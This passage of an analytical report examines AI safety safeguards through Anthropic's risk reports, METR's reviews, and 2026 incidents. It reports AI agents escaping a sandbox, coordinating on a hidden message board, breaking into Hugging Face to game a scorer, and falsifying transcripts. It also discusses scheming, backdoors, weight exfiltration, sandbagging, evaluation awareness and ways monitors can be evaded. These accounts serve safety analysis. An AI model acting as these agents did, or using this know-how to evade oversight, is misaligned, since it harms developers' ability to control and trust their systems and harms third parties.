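| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

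The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. The document didn't make agents test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Using both measures was the most reliable fix on the two programming tasks, although on the news task one model's teams remained 8 points behind its single agents.

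Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the program's safety did not reliably close it either. The difference seems to be that the safety lead had a clear duty that no one else shared, and the authority to carry it out.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The AI that read the records had each result in advance, which could have influenced its judgement, though it had to support its findings with quotations. The study compared a single worker with a divided team, so it supports Sagan's point about shirking but doesn't test his points about insiders or managers.

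### When redundancy still pays

Extra checks can help even if they make everyone somewhat less careful. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous cases, and adding a second reviewer makes both less attentive. If their misses are independent, the pair still misses fewer cases than the careful reviewer alone as long as each misses less than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. If their misses are correlated with a φ of 0.43, as for the two AI judges that Yang tested, the limit drops to about 19%.

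Redundancy is safest when the existing measure can't react to the new one. A fixed rule catches the same cases whether or not another filter runs after it, although each filter can still add false refusals. Human reviewers and AI agents may become less careful when someone else also checks the work. To test for this, the developer can insert known dangerous cases into their ordinary work, without telling them which, and compare the first reviewer's miss rate before and after adding the second. If the rate rises past the limit, making one reviewer responsible for the final decision would probably help more than adding a third.

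## Risk reports by developers and their outside reviewers

Experiments test a few safeguards at a time, but a company that already uses powerful models in its own systems has to judge all its measures together, including combinations nobody has tested. Anthropic does this in risk reports, which explain how its AI could cause a catastrophe, why the company thinks this is unlikely, and how much risk remains.

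A risk report is a portfolio analysis of a working company. The columns of its coverage matrix are the pathways to harm. The rows include claims about safeguards and about what the models can do and are inclined to do. The final rating is a judgement of residual risk.

Anthropic (2025) piloted the format by checking each pathway against the models' abilities and tendencies, the chance of detection and other factors. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the company's safety policy. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only staff use. It considers how much risk Anthropic adds to the risk from other developers, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

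The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and describes the situation as of 15 July. It covers three threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment has the most formal argument and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall.

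### Eight pathways and eight claims

The misalignment threat is that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen:

1. The model holds back effort across safety research.
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors, or hidden flaws, in code to help later misaligned models.
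4. It corrupts the data that will train later models.
5. It copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission or oversight.
7. It undermines research at other major AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The invented company had a single column for its internal agent, which may not be enough to cover the pathways on Anthropic's list. Locks on the weights work directly against the fifth pathway but do nothing about a model that puts little effort into safety research. In the first four pathways, the harm comes through later research or later models, so nothing may look wrong at the time.

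The company's claims depend on a few definitions. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the pathways. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. These are the eight claims:

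1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without detection.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment.
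6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered is low.

Anthropic connects these claims with a formula. For each of three kinds of misalignment, the risk is

p · h · u

where p is the chance that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The sum of the three is the risk from the eight pathways, leaving aside deliberately engineered misalignment. The company fills in the terms with words instead of numbers:

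| Kind of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | not rated | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | low when combined with chance (Claim 4) | low (Claim 5) |

Known misalignment is common, as Anthropic has seen in its own models, so the argument in that row relies on the harm being small. The argument in the second row relies almost entirely on pervasive misalignment being unlikely to exist.

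Most of the terms in the formula depend on Claim 1, although it isn't a term itself. Anthropic hasn't observed severe misalignment and infers that it is probably absent, which follows only if a model could not hide it. The company accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. In a fault tree, Claim 1 would be like the activity log that three monitors share.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes Claim 6 for a related reason. If a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, it has already got past the tests and monitors meant to reveal it, so those safeguards are unlikely to stop the harm. Suppose the company estimates from ordinary misbehaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent 30% of harm. If they fail to prevent 90% of the harm from a model that has already escaped notice, the company's estimate of this part of the risk is a third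 of what it should be.

### Reversible and irreversible threats, internal and external use

Claim 5 has four parts because different threats need different safeguards. The first covers reversible threats from models that staff use internally, and the second covers models withholding effort. The third covers irreversible threats from internal use, and the fourth covers use by customers.

Detecting a threat after the event can be enough if the threat is reversible. Anthropic's main monitoring of its internal agents is asynchronous, so it examines records after the agents have acted. If this monitoring finds a backdoor before anyone has used it, staff can remove the code. But if a model has copied its weights to outside computers, staff cannot be sure of recovering them. Protection against such copying therefore depends much more on measures that block it, such as weight security and sandboxes.

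Anthropic considers the fifth and sixth pathways the most likely ways for internal use to cause irreversible harm. It argues that it would probably notice a model that escaped or kept running without permission, and that it could then limit the damage. thezvi accepts that long-running activity inside the company would probably leave traces, but doesn't accept that the company could limit the damage after an escape. A coverage matrix should therefore have separate cells for preventing an escape and for responding to one, where the evidence is much weaker.

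Anthropic addresses withheld effort in a separate argument because it may involve no suspicious action. It thinks withheld effort would not do catastrophic damage by itself and that the company might well catch it. thezvi finds this convincing for a model that consciously underperforms, but less so for one that lacks motivation for some kinds of work.

Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models. It also argues that such harm is less likely than harm from internal use, because outside use is smaller in volume and more cautious. But in its February report, the company acknowledged that it knew less about how outsiders used its models, and it expected those users to include governments and other AI developers. Anthropic may therefore be least able to see what happens in the seventh and eighth pathways, where it depends on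 safeguards that other organisations run.

### A backdoor, from the first attempt to the rating

The third pathway resembles the invented company's scenario of an agent that plants a flaw in code. Anthropic first argues that its models are probably not inclined to do this. The misbehaviour it has seen mostly looks like excessive effort to complete the task, and in its assessments it has found no hidden plan to help later models.

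The company then considers what would happen if that were wrong. It argues that a model would probably need many attempts, that many of those would happen where monitors run, that a monitor would probably notice at least one, and that staff could then deal with the problem. Each step depends on something different:

| Step | What it depends on | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't inclined to plant backdoors | alignment assessments and experience with earlier models | a model that behaves differently when tested |
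| It would need many attempts | limits on the model's abilities | a more capable model that needs only one |
| Many attempts happen where monitors run | wide coverage of internal use | work in a setting without a monitor |
| A monitor or code reviewer notices one | readable reasoning and good judgement by the monitor | concealed reasoning, or mistakes that models share |
| Staff remove the backdoors in time | good records and a quick investigation | slow follow-up, or a backdoor that nobody can trace |

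An argument can be unconvincing even if each of its steps is likely to hold. If each of the last four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the safeguards stop the plan in 66% of cases. With an 80% chance for each step, the figure falls to 41%.

Needing many attempts makes a model easier to catch only if the attempts differ. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each of ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one. But if the model hides all ten in the same way, and the monitor either detects that method every time or never does, the chance stays at 20%.

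Code review is the main safeguard in this argument that can act before the backdoor takes effect. thezvi reads the report as implying that people no longer do most internal code reviews. Anthropic's automated reviewer and the two main monitors are all Claude models. Given how much the AI judges in Yang's experiment overlapped, a coverage matrix shouldn't count these three as independent protections unless they have been tested on the same backdoors.

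The last step, removing the backdoors, is the least developed. Anthropic writes that it "should be possible" and that the company would invest the necessary resources if required. thezvi asks for an if-then commitment that states what would trigger this work and what it would involve. Until Anthropic makes one, the cell describes an intention. Anthropic rates the risk as "low" for all eight pathways together, so a reader cannot tell how much of the remaining risk comes from this one.

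### How evaluation awareness could defeat several arguments at once

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, have not shown it.
- Researchers who deliberately trained models to be misaligned got behaviour that was easy to spot.
- A model is unlikely to behave badly in use without having done so in training.
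- Thorough alignment assessments of the current models have not found it.

According to the report's headings, the first and last reasons make such misalignment "unlikely", the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". The combined rating would follow if the reasons were separate lines of evidence, but they all depend on models behaving much the same under observation as elsewhere. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only in them could therefore undermine all four reasons.

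Suppose that a model is severely misaligned and that each of the four lines of evidence has a 20% chance of failing to reveal it. If the failures are independent, all four fail in 0.16% of cases. Now add a 5% chance that the model recognises when it is being observed and hides its misalignment, so that all four fail together. The chance that all four fail rises to about 5.2%, more than 30 times as high. A fifth line of evidence of the same kind would lower it only to 5.0%. One that still worked when the model recognised tests would lower it to about 1.5%, even if it missed 30% of misaligned models.

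The problem also affects claims other than Claim 3. Researchers look for covert capabilities largely through tests, and a model could deliberately underperform on these, which would weaken Claim 1. Claim 4 concerns misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and one of those could be when a model believes nobody is testing it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also says models may understand how it monitors them better than researchers believe, which would weaken Claim 5.

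An experiment in Anthropic's August report shows how a model's recognition of a test can change the result. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward in its tasks, and it then cheated more often on impossible coding problems. When they described the same problems as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less. In its reasoning, it often explained that it was expected not to cheat in the evaluation. Before this training, the description made little difference to how often the model cheated. The researchers produced the tendency on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is. A monitor could also have read the model's written reasoning.

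Anthropic believes that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. It has made some tests more realistic by basing them on records of real internal work, and it plans to keep developing arguments that don't depend on realistic tests. Its main example is monitoring models in everyday use. This is sensible redundancy, although monitors can only catch problems that show in the model's reasoning or actions. If newer models recognise tests more often, the company should give the assessments less weight, even if the results look as good as before.

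Another common cause could be training that too closely resembles the tests. Anthropic asked Claude to review the risk assessment and published its comments, which include this concern. A model's review of an argument about its own safety is hardly independent, but it can point out a weakness that people can verify.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

To support Claim 7, Anthropic says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that these eight pathways cover the possibilities it could identify. For each, it believes either that the pathway is unlikely or that it would detect the problem and respond before catastrophic harm occurred. The February report listed the same eight pathways and briefly discussed others.

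thezvi thinks the list is useful but can't support such a broad conclusion. Having good answers to eight threats says little about a ninth, because the company developed its answers with those eight in mind. A fairer check would be to see how well its safeguards handle threats that it had not considered when it designed them.

Analysts can use real incidents as a rough version of this check. In tests of their hacking ability, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways. An analyst should ask what would have happened if a more capable model had done the same thing, and whether that belongs in a new column, though the company can fairly reply that the list is for catastrophes and that none of these incidents became one.

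The August report also defines the threat more narrowly than the February report, which included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. According to thezvi, the August definition leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. It would therefore no longer cover a model that damages safety research through carelessness, although the research would be just as unreliable. Cyberattacks are also not among the August report's three main threats.

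### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It added that it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. In August, it raised the rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

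Two weeks before the August report, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company's first search had missed. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so the incidents are stronger evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice a problem than about the models' intentions. As thezvi points out, Anthropic found the first three only when it searched old records after an incident at OpenAI. This late discovery weakens Claim 5, which requires Anthropic to notice serious misbehaviour in time.

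The company also wrote that it was less confident than in earlier reports about what its best model, Model 2, could do, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Some of its arguments rely on models being unable to carry out a catastrophic plan, so better safeguards may have to replace that protection as models improve.

Anthropic still thought its detailed arguments probably supported "very low", but it chose "low" because of the added uncertainty. thezvi notes that "very low" would be inconsistent with Claim 8, which rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as low, because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The new rating also leaves out honest mistakes, which should reduce the measured risk, so the rise from February may be larger than the two ratings suggest.

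thezvi would call the risk "medium". Neither side can prove the other wrong, because no strict definitions separate "very low", "low" and "medium". The February report gives some idea of scale by giving priority to harms that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. But that describes the size of the harm, not how likely it is. A funder could not put "low" into an expected-loss calculation, or tell whether a new safeguard had reduced the risk by a tenth or by nine-tenths.

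A rating also assumes that the safeguards behind it are running. The August report disclosed that some biological-weapons classifiers had been inactive for 11 months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

### What METR agreed with and what it questioned

The main outside reviewer of these reports is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and their risks. It has often been more willing to accept Anthropic's conclusions than the arguments for them.

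This began with the 2025 pilot. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly about how confident Anthropic could be that no misaligned reasoning was going undetected. Claim 1 of the August 2026 report depends on the same issue.

METR next examined two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and the other shared with it on 3 March. It saw the unredacted text and other internal material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts would benefit from further analysis. METR published both reviews together, with an appendix on how they differed, because it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

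METR also reviewed the part of the February *Risk Report* on automated research. METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where non-public evidence informed its conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access only to the company's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not whether the monitors worked as Anthropic described. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

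METR had far more access for the part on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated how much progress was speeding up.

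A reviewer can reasonably accept a developer's risk rating but reject some of the reasons given for it. The reviewer might, for instance, think the risk is low mainly because current models lack an ability they would need to cause harm. For a portfolio analysis, the reasons matter more than the rating. If the reviewer in this example is right, a company that credits its alignment assessments for the low risk might cut back on monitoring just as more capable models make it more necessary.

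### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

Most outside reviews start from a company's written argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead chose the scenario and made its own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. This is close to the sixth pathway on Anthropic's list. It divided the evidence into three parts:

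- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards?

Means, motive and opportunity correspond roughly to abilities, intentions and safeguards in a company's own report. Each involves different evidence and remedies. Tests of ability show whether the agents have the means. Alignment training is supposed to remove the motive, while access limits and monitoring reduce the opportunity. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a company could in principle prevent it by reliably removing any one.

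METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust, meaning able to survive serious efforts to find and stop them. This is more informative than a single rating because it shows that the safeguards might not have prevented the first step and that the agents' limited ability was an important barrier to the later ones.

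AI models' limited ability protects people for now, but it isn't a safety measure, and the protection weakens as models improve. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A coverage matrix should list limited ability separately from the safeguards and set an early date for reviewing it.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its agents. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, got past the monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models.

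The result supports Anthropic's reliance on monitoring, but it also shows how much that monitoring depends on being able to read a model's plans. If a model could plan without writing anything revealing, Claim 1 would be false and the monitors would lose much of their value. An alignment assessment and a monitor would look like separate protections in a matrix, even though this one ability could defeat both.

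METR's report on four companies adds to what a company reports about itself. METR could test the most capable internal models, examine their unedited reasoning, and use non-public information about how each company monitored them. It assessed companies instead of individual models, so models that were never released still counted. It also didn't have to accept one company's view of which scenario mattered. However, METR assessed only one kind of scenario and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell from the report which of the four has the largest gap.

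### Access and control over publication

How much an outside review can show depends on what the reviewer may see and publish. METR's arrangements have varied widely:

| Arrangement | What METR could see | What the company could control |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* | internal models with their reasoning, and non-public information | use of its own non-public information; it could also withdraw silently before approving any |
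| August report, misalignment | the internal risk report only | publication of the review, and any part of its text |
| August report, automated research | a private version, extensive internal data and staff interviews | use of non-public information |
| New terms announced in October | nearly everything the company's own risk team sees, for six METR employees | information in a few predefined categories |

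Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review, but it allowed publication and made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. This is reassuring about one review, but readers would learn more from a series of favourable reviews if they knew that a company could not have blocked an unfavourable one.

The companies had no right to approve the final text of the *Frontier Risk Report*, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It takes no payment from them for its work, but they give it computing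 credits and access to models.

Redactions can be justified, since a detailed description of a monitor's weaknesses would help someone evade it, but they also make conclusions harder for others to check. In the review of automated research, METR could not publish its more detailed estimates of how much progress had sped up. It was allowed to say when redactions affected its conclusions, so readers knew that important evidence was missing.

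Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the new terms remove Anthropic's veto. The terms still exclude users' data, legal material and details of how the models are built. The last exclusion could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read, because that would affect the alignment assessments, the monitors and Claim 1 together.

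## Incidents that tested whole sets of safeguards

Incidents show how a company's safeguards work together in practice, including in places the company hadn't thought to examine for its risk report. Two failures that became public in the summer of 2026 each involved several safeguards. At Anthropic, classifiers against biological weapons did not run on one group of platforms for 11 months. At OpenAI, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company.

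The same questions apply to both incidents. Which safeguards were documented, and which were working? What did the safeguards have in common? How did the company find the failure, and what had its earlier analysis left out?

### Eleven months without classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's blocking classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. But The Next Web reported that until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

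Several measures were supposed to cover these contractors. Classifiers would block dangerous exchanges, a log would record them for review, and outside vendors would vet the contractors they supplied. A single flag, meant only for internal use, switched off both the blocking and the logging. The vetting continued, but at many vendors it could not have stopped even a low-level attacker. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

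Testing the classifiers would not have exposed this common-cause failure, because they worked wherever they ran. The lack of logging also hid the fact that dangerous requests would not be blocked, since a log can be empty either because nobody has made such a request or because requests aren't being recorded. A developer can detect this kind of failure by regularly sending a known dangerous test request through every route to a model and confirming that the classifier blocks it and that the log records it.

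The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the 11 months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

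The search is reassuring but has weaknesses. It relied on one model to recognise dangerous requests, including disguised ones. It also examined red-teaming least closely, although Anthropic thought an attacker could have obtained that role. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. Even if a perfect search found no misuse among 50,000 people, the underlying rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another group of the same size would include, on average, three people who misused their access.

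Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* while the gap was still open. The company now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A coverage matrix that marked the classifiers as "prevents" would have been right for the public chatbot but wrong for these platforms. It would have needed a separate column for contractors, who used the same models by a different route.

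Anthropic has since corrected its February rating. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the chemical and biological rating rose from "very low" to "low but not negligible". The misalignment rating, which is separate, also rose. Raising the rating makes sense even though the search found no harm, because a rating covers what could happen as well as what did. Anthropic also now considers it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

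In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. An outsider told Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. But the access had already been open for several weeks, so detection was much weaker than response.

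### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Instead, agents found ways to communicate with each other and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

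Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

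The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they did it. The attack therefore gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the message board. But a single agent started the main board, and hundreds of others then built on each other's discoveries to do things none could have done alone. If each agent independently had a one in 10,000 chance of starting such a board, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would do so is about 95%. Alignment training that works for nearly every agent may therefore be inadequate when so many run at once and can find each other.

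METR's investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its response, its planned fixes and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR wrote that no redactions were important to its conclusions except where noted in its report.

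The account of the safeguards comes mostly from OpenAI itself, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The table's last column gives OpenAI's conclusions after the incident.

| Safeguard | State during the evaluation | OpenAI's later conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | deliberately off | would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe |
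| Standard instructions and software used in products | absent | can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer |
| Automatic review of risky actions | absent | would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | not running on this evaluation | would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Sandbox and network limits | running, but agents got past them | need several independent barriers |
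| Security monitoring | running, and raised alerts | some early signals should have led to a faster response |

The conclusions about safeguards that were off come from tests after the incident, when OpenAI knew what to look for. The claim about monitoring applies to OpenAI's system in late August, and the company had used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. If the hundredfold reduction had applied equally to the 700 attackers, seven agents would have remained. They might have achieved much less than 700, or one of them might have found a way in.

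A single internal service undermined several of the barriers. OpenAI ran it so that agents could install software packages, and many research jobs used it with the same login credential. The service could reach the internet, although the agents could not do so directly. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used it both to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Keeping agents apart and keeping them offline both depended on this service, so they were not independent protections.

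In The Stack, Jason Keirstead, a technology executive at the security company LangGuard AI, questioned why the sandboxed agents could reach a caching proxy (a server that fetches and stores outside material) and called the connection unnecessary. If he is right, removing it would have been better than monitoring it. OpenAI has since removed the package service from the affected research environment.

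The agents' records could be another shared weakness. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements may refer to different records, but the difference matters if several monitors read the same log, because falsifying it could mislead all of them.

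### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had received several warnings that its containment was failing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the package service to communicate and move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

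The package service then failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders fixed the known weaknesses, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The response leaders did not know how significant the communication between agents was. By the next day, agents had built a new board and regained access to the internet.

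Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it linked the agents to the break-in the next day, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files.

The responses to the three warnings before the break-in had a common weakness, because nobody with the authority to stop the work had connected the warnings. Adding another detector would not have fixed this. If each warning had instead had an independent 50% chance of leading staff to shut down the evaluation, there would have been an 87.5% chance of at least one doing so. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

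OpenAI had handled an earlier problem more cautiously. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. When the model failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

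OpenAI's written policy also left room for the July incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but during development only for models at the top level, "Critical". A research model below Critical that the company never planned to deploy could therefore fall outside both requirements. After the incident, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts were questioning whether OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. One sign of that level is the ability to carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance.

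This rule requires safeguards during development only once a company knows that a model is Critical, but the company may need to run a dangerous test to find that out. It is safer to protect the first test as if the model had already crossed the threshold.

### When an evaluation creates the danger

OpenAI had a reason to switch off its classifiers, because measuring an agent's full hacking ability requires removing at least some of the protections against it. If a classifier blocks the agent's hacking attempts, the score reflects the classifier as well as the agent's ability. A developer could then underestimate what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards, and protect it too weakly after release.

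Other choices that made the test more thorough also made it riskier. OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now trains agents to report a broken task or stop safely, instead of trying ever riskier ways to finish it.

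Many protections, however, don't distort the measurement. A classifier that blocks hacking changes the score, and an instruction to be cautious can too, but a monitor that only reads records need not affect it, and stronger sandbox isolation shouldn't either. The absence of reasoning monitors is therefore much harder to justify than the absence of classifiers. A model that knows about a monitor could behave differently, and stopping a suspicious run would lose some data, but these drawbacks are small compared with a break-in.

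A developer that removes a safeguard for a test should therefore add another that covers the same scenario without affecting the test result. In the invented company's matrix, capability evaluations had the entry "informs a decision" for the internal agent. They also need the entry "raises the risk", and the evaluation environment needs its own column. Otherwise, the company would credit the test with reducing a risk that the test creates.

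The danger extends beyond one company and its own premises. The break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests, which Anthropic disclosed this summer, happened in environments run by outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also reported a similar incident. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than they should have. Such controls address a weakness common to the July incident and the classifier gap: protections reduced for one purpose can end up being used where they aren't safe.

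### Estimating reliability from known failures

An investigation can trace a failure to a shared flag or service that nobody had listed as a common cause. It can also reveal a setting that the analysis left out, such as the contractors' platforms. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active during an incident, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR also wants them to check whether the planned fixes would address the root cause. Those answers would let an analyst correct individual cells in a matrix of safeguards and threat scenarios.

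A company can't tell from incidents how often its safeguards work, because most successes go unseen. Suppose it knows of three escapes from its sandboxes. If agents made ten attempts, the sandboxes stopped 70% of them, but if agents made 3,000, the sandboxes stopped 99.9%. The company might not know how many attempts there were. Some escapes may also have gone unnoticed, in which case even the count of failures is too low.

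Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. The agents in July were conspicuous because they crashed a service and left thousands of messages, so a less conspicuous group might still be unknown. A company that designs its safeguards around the July incident could become very good at stopping message boards but miss other kinds of failure. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it wants general methods that also work against new forms of misalignment.

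To estimate a success rate, a company needs to record both successes and failures over repeated attempts under conditions it controls. OpenAI's new tests of its containment could provide such a record, at least for the kinds of attack they include.

### How OpenAI rearranged its safeguards

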